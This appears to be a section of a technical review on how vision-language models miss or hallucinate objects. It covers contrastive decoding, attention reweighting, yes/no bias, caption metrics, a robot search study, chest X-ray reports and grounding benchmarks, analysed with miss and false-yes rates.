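Some of the reported gains come instead from the plausibility constraint, which can turn sampling into greedy decoding. Papers on contrastive decoding often use sampling, where the model picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, rather than greedy decoding, where it always takes the likelier answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% for a cell phone that wasn't there, so sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β set to 0.1, the constraint discards any answer with a probability below 9.12%, a tenth of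 the top answer's. This removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, as it would under greedy decoding.

In Yin and colleagues' results across three models and the three GQA sets, VCD improved accuracy over sampling by an average of 2.0 points, and this constraint alone improved it by 1.4. That is about 70% of the gain, although they attribute nearly all of it to the constraint.

### One constant for every question

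If contrastive decoding mainly moves the threshold, adding the same number to every margin should work as well. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images and again LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tried constants from −6 to +6, and also replaced each method's per-question adjustments with their average.

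| Method | Plain decoding | Contrastive decoding | Its average push for every question | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% | 86.86% |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% | 86.89% |
| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% | 86.89% |

(The small differences between runs come from the computation, which isn't perfectly repeatable.)

The best constant, about +0.85, beat all three methods without using any information about the image. Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to score it, which slightly inflates its score, but a single number can overfit 9,000 questions only a little. For VCD and SID, even applying the method's average adjustment to every question worked better than using its individual adjustments.

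Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result. With plain decoding, the model found 3,453 of 4,500 present objects and answered "yes" to 257 of 4,500 questions about absent ones, so d′ is about 2.3 and c about +0.4. Moving the threshold to the midpoint should raise accuracy to 87.6%, slightly higher than with the constant.

VCD's individual adjustments also usually went in the wrong direction. Correcting a false "yes" requires lowering the margin when the object is absent, but VCD raised it for 96.5% of the false "yes" answers. The average increase was 3.32, close to the 3.60 for correct ones. ICD lowered the margin for false "yes" answers by only 0.17 on average, which rarely changed the answer because the median margin was 3.16.

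Bendre and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present. From the eighth of the 32 layers, it scored a present object higher than an absent one about 96% of the time. They conclude that the model has information that contrastive decoding fails to use. But a d′ of 2.3 implies that the model's final margins would rank such a pair correctly about 95% of the time. The final answer therefore seems to use nearly all of the information the classifier found, and the constant achieves most of the remaining gain available from a better threshold.

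Some evidence favours contrastive decoding. SID beat plain decoding by 0.42 points, and raised the margin by only 1.61 for false "yes" answers, compared with 3.11 for correct ones. Its adjustments therefore contain some information about the image, although SID still pushed most false answers further towards "yes". The tests of individual adjustments used only one old model, and newer models might respond differently.

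VCD reduced the miss rate from about 23% to 17% in this test, while the false-yes rate rose from 6% to 13%. An overseer who relies on a "no" may welcome that change. But adding a constant also reduces misses, and it doesn't require running the model twice.

The results are similar for captions, where there is no yes/no threshold to move. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 57.2% of captions produced with VCD mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 50.0% with greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustments with random noise of similar size, the figure was 51.4%.

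### Moving attention away from the system tokens

Contrastive decoding changes the scores at the end of the computation. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, changed the attention weights, which the model computes earlier. When a model processes a token, it divides 100% of the weight among that token and the ones before it. A token's share determines how much it contributes to the result. In many VLMs, more than 70% of the weight goes to "system" tokens, a start marker and some standard instructions that come before the image. These tokens contain almost nothing about the question or the picture.

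Chan and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last eight of its 32 layers, they moved all the weight on the system tokens to the image and the question, in proportion to the weights these already had. Weights of 70% for the system tokens, 20% for the image and 10% for the question would become 0%, 66.7% and 33.3%.

The change made the model answer "yes" less often on all six main benchmarks and improved accuracy on five. On HallusionBench, a collection that includes optical illusions and reasoning questions, "yes" answers fell from 89.8% to 59.6%, and accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%. The correct answer was "yes" for 42.2% of the questions. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME, a general test on which the model had already answered "yes" too rarely before the change.

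For questions about whether an object is present, the results look much like another shift in the threshold for answering "yes". The table covers POPE and BEAF, a test in which researchers digitally removed objects from photographs. The miss and false-yes rates are calculated from the accuracies and shares of "yes" answers in the paper.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
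|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7% → 88.4% | 8% → 19% | 20% → 8% |
| POPE, random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 10% → 19% | 9% → 3% |
| POPE, popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 10% → 19% | 14% → 5% |
| POPE, adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 10% → 19% | 26% → 10% |

The model missed about twice as many objects on every set. On the adversarial set, d′ rose only from 1.9 to 2.1, which may reflect slightly better discrimination or the unequal variation described above. Accuracy on that set improved because the model had given so many false "yes" answers, but the reliability of a "no" fell from 88% to 82%, so an overseer who receives a "no" was better off with the original model.

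With plain decoding on POPE's random COCO set, LLaVA-1.5-7B also answered "yes" more often in this experiment (49.7% of the time) than in the one by Yin and colleagues (39.2%). The wording of the question or the way researchers read the answer may explain the difference, so a model's yes-bias isn't fixed, and a measurement from one study may not hold in another.

Chan and colleagues attribute the wrong "yes" answers to attention to the system tokens rather than to a threshold. They argue that this attention makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the scene, which fails on questions that depend on details, and that the model then defaults to "yes". Their other interventions show at least that the cause isn't simply too little attention to the image. Doubling the image's weight in selected parts of the model barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench. Accuracy rose to 58.0% when all of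 the freed weight went to the question, compared with 51.5% when it all went to the image.

They also have evidence that the effect is specific to yes/no answers. NaturalBench contains yes/no questions and questions with two options, A and B. Moving the attention raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.0% on the yes/no questions, but only from 68.9% to 69.3% on the A/B questions. The share of question pairs with both answers correct rose by 13 points for yes/no and by 2 points for A/B. If the model had become much better at seeing, accuracy on the A/B questions should have risen more.

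The intervention worked about as well on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a related model with better training. It gave no consistent improvement on the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, and it improved Qwen2-VL-7B, which is from a different family, by at most 0.5%. The result may therefore apply more to the smaller LLaVA models than to VLMs in general.

### The "no" lean of language models

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether five language models, including GPT-4o, tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, as people answering surveys do. Given only text, the models tended to answer no instead, so a VLM's yes-bias may not come from the language model it contains.

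The questions were about legal texts. A neutral version asked whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void", and a yes/no version asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o gave 1,265 negative answers to the 3,394 neutral questions and 2,145 to the yes/no ones. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

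Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, based on a version that asks "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. The counts don't support this very well. GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "valid" 2,129 times in the neutral version, so a preference for "no" should have produced more than 2,129 "no" answers here. GPT-4o gave 1,476, and the number fell for the other four models too. The models seem to have leaned towards rejecting the statement rather than towards a particular word. A habit of choosing the first option could also account for part of the difference, because the neutral version always listed the positive option first.

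Either way, the models gave more negative answers to a simple question of the form "Is this X?" This makes it harder to assume that language models agree by default, as do the answers VLMs give without any image. The language model could still be a source of yes-bias in VLMs, because Braun tested different models on very different material.

### What happens when the image is missing

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs questions from POPE while blacking out parts of the image, adding noise or removing the image. In one version, the models could answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". Without an image, "unknown" is the only sensible answer, but LLaVA-1.5-7B and three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to all 300 questions. InternVL3-8B answered "no" most of the time and "unknown" to 11%, and Molmo-7B answered "no" almost every time. Gemma-3-12B was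 the exception, answering "yes" to 36% of the questions whether or not the missing photograph had contained the object.

A model can therefore answer "no" without any visual evidence. Its d′ is then zero, and its "no" is correct as often as the object is absent. An overseer can guard against this by also asking about something known to be in the photograph. A "no" to that question suggests that the model didn't receive the image, although a "yes" doesn't show that it examined every part of the image.

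Removing only part of the image also led mainly to misses. The table's rates exclude "unknown" answers, and the blacked-out columns refer to the share of the image's area that was blacked out.

| Model | Miss rate, full image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8% | 22% | 39% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7% | 26% | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 26% | 42% | 100% |
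| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 26% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% | 14% | 18% | 64% |

For the first four models, the false-yes rate did not exceed 5% in any of these conditions. Many of the misses aren't failures of vision, since the black areas must have covered some of the objects completely. But the models could have answered "unknown", and these four never did when asked about blacked-out images. An overseer who thought the model had seen the whole photograph couldn't tell these "no" answers from ordinary ones.

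Some models answered "unknown" more often when the image was noisy. With heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B did so 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, while Qwen3-VL-8B never did. Whether a model answers "unknown" therefore depends on the model and on the kind of damage.

Lan and colleagues blacked out only the pixels of an object in each photograph, and between 67% and 94% of the answers were still "yes", depending on the model. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object reduced this to between 44% and 84%. A black silhouette in the shape of a dog is decent evidence of a dog, so the higher figures are less alarming than they seem. The rectangle also removes the outline, but "yes" may still be a reasonable guess about what is behind it.

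A more telling test used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer was clearly "no". On the 117 photographs that passed manual checks, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and Qwen3-VL-8B 34%. The same models wrongly answered "yes" to 1–12% of ordinary POPE questions. Much of the support for a "yes" evidently comes from the rest of the scene, as it did in POPE's adversarial questions.

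These results suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B and the Qwen3-VL models don't answer "yes" by default. They answered "no" when they had nothing to look at and "yes" when the scene made the object likely. A small object in an unusual place is then a bad case for an overseer, because the object itself provides little evidence and the scene provides none. (Misses may also have causes of their own, separate from those of false "yes" answers.)

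### Describing the picture as well as answering

Because yes/no answers are so sensitive to a threshold, it may help to have the model describe what it sees. Chan and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of strawberries on a pizza, taken from a collection of images that defy common sense, and asked whether the scene was normal and why. The original model answered "yes" and the version with redistributed attention answered "no", but both explanations described the picture in terms such as "not typical" and "unconventional". The original model had apparently detected the strawberries, and an overseer would have learned more from its explanation than from its "yes". This is a single example, and the question was about whether a scene is normal rather than whether an object is present.

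Asking for a description doesn't stop models from inventing objects when the image is missing, however. Lan and colleagues also asked the models to describe pictures from a benchmark called AMBER. The share of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object rose from 32.8% with the image to 95.5% without it. Yet the same model answered "no" to every POPE question about whether an object was present when it had no image. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 64.3% of its descriptions without the image.

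Still, an invented description is easier to catch than an unfounded "no", because the overseer can ask for a crop of anything it mentions.

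## Measurements of missed objects

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far to catch false "yes" answers, and the miss rates were a by-product. Fewer studies were designed to measure missed objects, and CHAIR, the most common metric for captions, does not count omissions.

### What captions leave out

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) has two versions, which Li and colleagues define as follows:

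- CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Neither formula includes objects that are in the image but not in the caption. If a photograph shows ten objects and the caption is "a man on a bench", both scores are zero, the best possible score, although the caption leaves out eight of the objects.

Li and colleagues asked five models to caption COCO images, using two instructions with almost the same meaning: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

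| Model | Words, "short caption" | CHAIR_S | Words, "brief description" | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |

The second instruction made four of the models write more, and their CHAIR scores roughly doubled or tripled. A longer caption mentions more objects, any of which can be wrong. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words under both instructions and had by far the lowest scores. It may also be more accurate about the objects it mentions, since its CHAIR_I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, was only about 2.5%. But captions that short must have left out much of what was in the busier photographs.

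Coverage measures these omissions. *AMBER* (2023), a hallucination benchmark, defines Cover as the percentage of annotated objects that the caption mentions. The caption about the man on the bench would score 2/10, or 20%. *AMBER* has 1,004 images annotated by hand, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), which describes coverage as object recall. A model can get a low CHAIR score by writing very little, or a high Cover score by listing everything that might be in such a scene, but it's hard to do well on both that way. *SAGE* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, therefore reports CHAIR_I and Cover together.

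However, *AMBER*'s combined score, ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1), leaves out Cover. F1 comes from separate yes/no questions, so a developer could shorten the captions without lowering the score.

Measuring missed objects requires asking a model about them directly. InstructBLIP recognised most objects when asked this way, so low coverage doesn't show that a model failed to see something.

### Weak recognition or low confidence

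*Two Causes, Not One* argues that wrong "no" and wrong "yes" answers have different causes. According to the paper, a model can miss an object because its vision encoder fails to recognise small or detailed objects, or because the encoder captures the object's features but the model has too little confidence in them when it puts them into words. False "yes" answers come from learned associations. For example, a model looks at a toilet and answers that there is a sink. Sinks and toilets appear together so often in training images that the model may have learned to treat part of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

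The first evidence for low confidence comes from a picture of a person holding a spoon. The model answered "no" when asked about a spoon, but some of its attention heads were focused on the right spot. Attention heads are the components that set how much each token contributes, and these ones usually locate whatever the text names. The paper concludes that the model had captured the spoon's features. However, this is only one picture, and a hand is an obvious place to look for a spoon. The same heads might have focused on an empty hand, in which case their attention would be weak evidence that the model recognised anything.

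The researchers then divided the visual tokens into those with high and low attention, and strengthened each group in turn. Strengthening the high-attention tokens made the model answer "yes" more often, and strengthening the low-attention tokens made it answer "no" more often, whether or not the object was present. A change in the model's threshold for answering "yes" would produce the same results, so this experiment doesn't rule out that explanation.

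Still, a model can make both kinds of error while using a single threshold for saying that an object is present. It may miss a spoon because the spoon is small and provides little evidence, and it may report an absent sink because a toilet in the image makes a sink seem likely. Moving the threshold will then reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

The paper's own method tries to do better than that. It relies on the observation that high-attention regions cluster when the object is present and scatter when it is absent. The method finds the centre of the top quarter of the visual tokens and slightly strengthens attention in a square around it. It then adds an amplified version of the resulting change to the model's internal state. If the image contains a spoon, the square should fall on it; otherwise, it should cover mostly irrelevant regions, which push the model towards "no".

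The paper reports accuracy and F1 on POPE's COCO questions, which are enough to calculate both error rates:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.7% → 18.3% | 2.1% → 2.1% |
| Popular | 24.2% → 16.9% | 6.2% → 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 23.8% → 22.0% | 9.0% → 6.4% |

These results look better than a shift in the threshold. Discrimination (d′) rises by between 0.1 and 0.3 on each set, whereas visual contrastive decoding more than doubled the false-yes rate on the adversarial set, to 20.5%, and reduced misses by only 3 points. But the numbers are a little odd. All three sets ask about the same present objects, so the miss rate after the change should be nearly the same in each, and it ranges from 16.9% to 22.0%. (Some of these misses will also be label errors.)

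The method lowered CHAIR_S in captions from 50.2% to 46.8%. Without a measure of coverage, we can't tell whether those captions mentioned more of the objects in the images or fewer objects overall.

### Searching for misses

Augustin and colleagues tried a small version of DASH in reverse, to look for photographs in which an object is visible but the model answers "no". A language model wrote descriptions of busy everyday scenes with the object off to one side, such as a kitchen counter with the object behind a jar of spices. The search then kept photographs in which the detector was confident the object was present and LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna answered "no".

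The reverse search found groups of such photographs, and Augustin and colleagues show three of them. They call the experiment a proof of concept because the detector performed worse in this direction, and they recommend replacing the detector before any larger search. They don't give an error rate, but the detector's task is harder here. In the original search, it could reject any photograph with the slightest sign of the object, and rejecting too many did little harm. In the reverse search, it has to establish that the object is present. If it reports an object that isn't there, the model's correct "no" is counted as a miss.

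A stricter threshold prevents some of these mistakes, but the search then keeps mainly objects that are easy to detect. People who checked the original search found that the detector had missed tiny mountain bikes, plush mice and coloured eggs. A reverse search with that detector would discard those photographs, so it could never find an object that both the detector and the model miss.

Augustin and colleagues also argue that a web-scale search is less useful for finding misses, since far fewer photographs contain a given object than lack it. They suggest that existing detection datasets are enough to check for them. But those datasets label only the objects that annotators noticed, and models seem to do worst on the ones that annotators overlooked.

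Their other results include a comparison of three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model. The table shows how often each version missed objects in ordinary test photographs, and how often it gave a false "yes" to photographs that DASH-LLM had found for PaliGemma.

| LLaVA-NeXT with | Miss rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 13% | 49% |
| Mistral | 17% | 31% |
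| Llama 3.0 | 19% | 26% |

The versions that were less likely to say an absent object was present also missed more objects that were there. Two versions of the Prismatic model with different vision encoders showed the same pattern. Either component can evidently make a model more or less likely to answer "yes".

### A robot looks for a blue chair

The clearest measurement of misses comes from *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-VL-8B checked for a target in images from four fixed cameras on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Each of four targets was photographed from 16 viewpoints with all four cameras, for 256 images in total. By human judgement, the target was visible in 63 images and not in the other 193.

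| Target | Images with the target visible | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue office chair | 15 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Red stool | 16 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Orange traffic cone | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Person | 16 | 1 | 6.2% |
| All | 63 | 21 | 33.3% |

The model gave no false "yes" answers on the 193 images without the target. Nobody had selected those images to mislead it, so this was an easier test than POPE's adversarial set.

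The system missed 12 of the 42 targets in clear view (28.6%) and 9 of the 21 that were partly visible or occluded (42.9%), so poor views don't explain all the misses.

Some of the 21 misses may have been hesitant "yes" answers. The system accepted a detection only if the model reported the target as visible with a confidence of at least 0.85 and an ambiguity of at most 0.15, cited direct visual evidence, and matched the target's identity.

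Simply paraphrasing the request changed none of the decisions on these 63 images, but asking for a broader category, such as "the chair" instead of "the blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses. In those 11 images, the model could evidently detect something of the right kind but didn't accept it as the specific target. These misses fit the low-confidence explanation better than the spoon case does. The broader request also led the system to accept a different chair in one image.

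The study tested only four objects in one indoor workspace, so its overall miss rate of 33.3% can't be taken as a general one. With more cones and fewer chairs, it would have been much lower. The model found the cone in all 16 images, but with so few images, its true miss rate for cones could still be as high as about 20%. The study does show that the same model under the same rule can detect one object reliably and miss another most of the time.

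An overseer who asks the same question about nearly the same picture six times learns little more than from asking once. Shrote and colleagues picked eight viewpoints from which the chair, stool or cone was visible, and had the robot visit each one six times, leaving in between. The result matched that of the previous visit in 36 of 40 cases, whereas about half would have matched if the visits had been independent. After a miss, the next visit was also a miss 87.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after a detection. They chose the viewpoints deliberately, so these percentages don't describe typical places in the room.

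The researchers then removed the objects and repeated the visits. The system correctly reported nothing all 48 times. But at the three viewpoints for the blue chair, it had also reported nothing on every visit while the chair was in plain view. Its answers were the same with and without the chair, so no rule that uses only these answers could determine whether the chair was there. The researchers also adapted a published method for updating beliefs after each look. They started from a 95% probability that the chair was there, and six reports of nothing reduced it to 2.9%, whether the chair was present or absent.

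Viewpoints further apart didn't help the model detect the chair either. Another attempt showed the model an earlier photograph of the target next to the current one and asked whether both contained the same object. The model answered no in all 12 comparisons with the target present and all 12 with the target removed.

In response, Shrote and colleagues made the robot stop treating the remembered place as a destination after a miss and explore elsewhere. The robot keeps the memory and doesn't record the object as gone, and a later sighting makes the place a possible destination again. In three test situations, a robot with no memory of its earlier failed check chose the old location every time, while the robot with the new rule never did. However, the new rule may also stop the robot from visiting a place where the chair still stands.

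### More objects and smaller ones

In the robot study, the objects and views varied together. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) used artificial scenes to vary only the number of objects. Each scene had one to five flat coloured shapes, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered one question about a colour that was present and one about a colour that was absent. With 50 scenes for each number of shapes, the error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five.

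The error rate combines misses with false "yes" answers. With five shapes, the model made 42 errors on 100 questions, 50 of which were about present colours, so the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 84%. More shapes might hide the right one, but they also give the model more chances to mistake one colour for another. The margins of error for two to five shapes overlap, although a separate comparison of 200 pairs of scenes confirmed that the error rate rose by 8.5 points from two shapes to three.

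In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured misses directly, using much newer models. They sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. Each request contained an image and an example of the target, and the model had to return the centre of every instance. The images included artificial scenes, architectural drawings and photographs.

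Shi and colleagues attribute misses to two quantities. The first is the number of visual tokens that an object spans along each side:

S = m × s / t,

where m is the object's size in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks before the model receives it, and t is the width of a token in pixels. One of their drawings is 11,236 pixels wide and 7,698 high. To fit into 2,500 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, it has to shrink to about 17% of its width, so a symbol 74 pixels wide arrives with about 13 pixels. S is then only 0.4.

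Recall rose gradually with S. The value of S at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 allows a cleaner test of the effect of token count because the user can change the number of tokens while keeping the image the same. With targets 8 pixels wide, its recall at the three settings was 0.44, 0.54 and 0.71, so more tokens alone reduced the miss rate from 56% to 29%.

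The distant pedestrian in the earlier street photograph is 15 pixels wide and 40 high, an average size of about 24 pixels. Even if the photograph isn't shrunk, S is about 0.8 with 32-pixel tokens. If the results carry over to photographs like this one, some models would miss such a pedestrian more than half the time, while others would usually find her.

The second quantity, L, is how much the model has to search and report in one request. Shi and colleagues cut drawings into tiles and sent eight of them in one request, without changing the scale. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47, although the typical request contained only four targets. A model can therefore miss an object that is large enough to recognise because there is so much else in the picture. Newer models can handle more targets per request. On one type of artificial image, GPT-5.6 could handle about 130 at a recall of about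 0.9, and GPT-6.1 more than 300.

These rates are for finding every instance of an object, not for answering whether one is present. If a drawing contains eight identical symbols, a model that overlooks half of them can still correctly answer "yes". The two tasks are closer for a single small object, but a yes/no question doesn't require a list of positions and doesn't usually come with a picture of the target.

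Cutting an image into overlapping pieces helped most when the objects were small. With the rule that Shi and colleagues recommend, recall rose significantly in five of ten combinations of model and data, in one case from 0.62 to 0.90. Precision rose significantly in six, so the extra detections didn't bring a larger share of false ones. In contrast, zooming in lowered DeepEyes-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial set. Cutting methods that shrink the pieces usually lowered recall. Sending more pixels could also make results worse. GPT-5.6's F1 on the full drawings fell from 0.89 to 0.33 in its high-resolution mode with reasoning.

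Users often don't know how much a service shrinks an image before passing it to the model. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models with an "eye exam" of five-character codes on plain backgrounds of different sizes, and recorded the smallest capital letters that each model read correctly half the time. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both needed letters about 4 pixels high. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, they needed 12 and 13 pixels, mostly because the services had shrunk the image. Qwen3.8-27B needed larger letters on a larger image (9.0 pixels instead of 5.4) even when its service hadn't shrunk the image, which suggests that shrinking isn't the only problem with large images.

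When the letters were far too small, the models almost always answered that they couldn't read them. However, a thick red ring around each code indicated that there was something to read. A pedestrian who takes up only a few pixels has no such marker, so the model may have no cue to express uncertainty.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photographs. Every question included the option that the image didn't show enough detail to tell. Cutting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 15 points. When a detail was lost, both families chose "not enough detail" about half the time. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all cases with a lost detail, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models.

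These questions were about properties, positions and other details, so none of the percentages is a miss rate for objects. They do suggest letting the model answer that it can't tell. For the Claude models, cutting up the photograph only after an unsure answer worked almost as well as always doing so, and a model that has to choose between "yes" and "no" can't give an unsure answer.

### Findings missed on chest X-rays

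A missed object matters more when it is a sign of disease. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* tested five VLMs on X-rays from 478 emergency department patients, comparing the reports the models wrote with the patients' actual findings. The table covers two major findings, lung opacity (an area that looks abnormally white) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). For each, it shows the model that missed the fewest cases and Lingshu, which missed the most.

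| Finding | Model | Missed | Falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | AIRead | 57 of 257 (22.2%) | 65 of 221 (29.4%) |
| Lung opacity | Lingshu | 215 of 257 (83.7%) | 24 of 221 (10.9%) |
| Pleural effusion | MedGemma | 57 of 202 (28.2%) | 69 of 276 (25.0%) |
| Pleural effusion | Lingshu | 159 of 202 (78.7%) | 27 of 276 (9.8%) |

Lingshu reported an opacity in 16.3% of the patients who had one and 10.9% of those who didn't, so its reports barely distinguished the two groups. When a report didn't mention an opacity, a clinician learned very little about whether the patient had one. A test that measured only hallucinations would still have made Lingshu look like the safest of the three models, because its false reports were fairly rare.

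The miss rate also depended heavily on the finding. The five models missed between 13% and 31% of enlarged hearts, but between 80% and 98% of cases of emphysema, a form of lung damage that is often hard to see on an X-ray. A single miss rate for "chest findings" would hide this difference. The figures come from emergency patients, more than half of whom had an opacity, so they may not hold for people at a routine screening, whose abnormalities may be smaller and fainter.

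Resolution may play a part here too. *CXR-LLaVA*, which describes another model that writes chest X-ray reports, reports that the model was poor at identifying pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It suggests that this may be partly because the model receives images of only 512 × 512 pixels with 256 shades of grey, while radiologists use sharper screens that can show more shades. This is plausible for a pneumothorax, which may be visible only as a thin line, but less convincing for a consolidation, which can fill a large part of the lung.

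## Tests of models that may return no box

A model asked to find "the man in the red shirt" can make the same two mistakes as a model answering a yes/no question. It can draw a box around something else when nobody fits the description, or return no box when the man is there. Researchers call this task referring expression comprehension. Older tests of it guaranteed that the target was in the image. In the generalised version, a description may fit one object, several or none, so the correct output is sometimes no box.

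A model can return an empty box without searching the image. *PostAlign* (2025) describes a model that can produce a special rejection token. The software assigns an empty box to that token directly and skips the component that normally computes boxes, so the empty box gives an overseer no more information than the word "no". Other systems leave a fuller record, but an overseer still has to judge whether it establishes that the object is absent or only shows where the system looked and how weak the evidence was.

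### Two accuracies that belong together

The most widely used test is gRefCOCO, which pairs COCO photographs with descriptions that have one target, several or none. Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, count about 209,000 training examples, of which only 9.1% have no target. There are two test sets, one about people (around 19,000 examples) and one about other objects (around 16,000). Researchers report two accuracies:

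- **N-acc** is the share of descriptions without a target for which the system returns nothing. It corresponds to the true negative rate.
- **T-acc** is the share of descriptions with a target for which the system returns something. It corresponds to one minus the miss rate.

T-acc doesn't depend on whether the box is in the right place. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, P-acc, which requires a correct box for every target and no extra boxes. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A model can therefore fail on P-acc by refusing a target that is present or by placing a box badly.

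A system that never returns a box has a perfect N-acc and a T-acc of zero. Yang and colleagues unintentionally produced a similar result when they trained a model to prefer correct answers to its own misplaced boxes. Its P-acc fell to 0.6%, and they suspect that it learned to avoid boxes altogether. Its N-acc was 65.8%, higher than the 61.1% of the method they recommend.

A combined score can hide the same problem. *VIRO*, the system that outputs either a box or the empty set, was tested on first-person videos in which the target is visible in only some frames. It was correct on 51.9% of all frames, slightly more than the 51.1% for a model trained on such videos. But it found the target in only 36.2% of the frames that showed it, compared with 53.0% for the trained model, so its overall lead came entirely from frames without the target.

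### Boxes around things that aren't there

Subtracting N-acc from 100% gives the share of absent targets for which a system returned a box. The table combines gRefCOCO results from Yang and colleagues and from *VIRO*.

| System | Absent people given a box | Absent objects given a box |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told it may return nothing | 52.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.8% | 29.8% |
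| Qwen3-VL-235B | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Grounding DINO (a detector) | 77.2% | 84.0% |
| ViperGPT (writes a program for each request) | 99.8% | 99.9% |

These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Size alone doesn't seem to help, since Qwen3-VL-4B drew fewer false boxes than a model in the same family with almost 60 times as many parameters.

Yang and colleagues attribute the boxes that models draw for absent objects to training. If every training example has a target, a random box occasionally overlaps it and earns some credit, while "none" is always wrong. The model therefore learns to draw a box for every image.

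An instruction sometimes makes a model less likely to return a box for an absent object. *VIRO* reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-72B was told to return an empty list if the object was absent, it returned no box for 47.3% of absent people, up from 3.1% without the instruction. The share of present people it located fell only from 94.7% to 91.7%. But Yang and colleagues report that such instructions failed with their base model.

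Drawing boxes and answering yes/no questions also seem to be fairly separate skills. Yang and colleagues' training made a model much better at returning no box when it should, but its POPE score rose only from 83.6 to 83.7. So if a model answers "no" and then draws a box when asked where the object is, the box alone is little reason to doubt the "no". The overseer should check what is inside the box.

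For many of these absent targets, the image may still contain an object of the kind named, but none that fits the whole description. FineCops-Ref, which Yang and colleagues used for training, creates descriptions without a target by editing images or changing a few words, such as "in front of" to "behind". Only 36.1% of those in their training sample involved a change of object, and the rest involved a change of attribute, relation or word order. An empty result for "the dog behind the sofa" therefore doesn't mean that there is no dog, and N-acc on such a test isn't the true negative rate for "is there a dog?"

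### Training a model to refuse

The obvious remedy is to include examples without a target in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways on the same 2,000 examples, half with a target and half without. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the correct answers. DPO trains it to make a correct answer more likely relative to a wrong one. GRPO samples eight answers to each request and reinforces those that score above their average.

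| Training | P-acc | N-acc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
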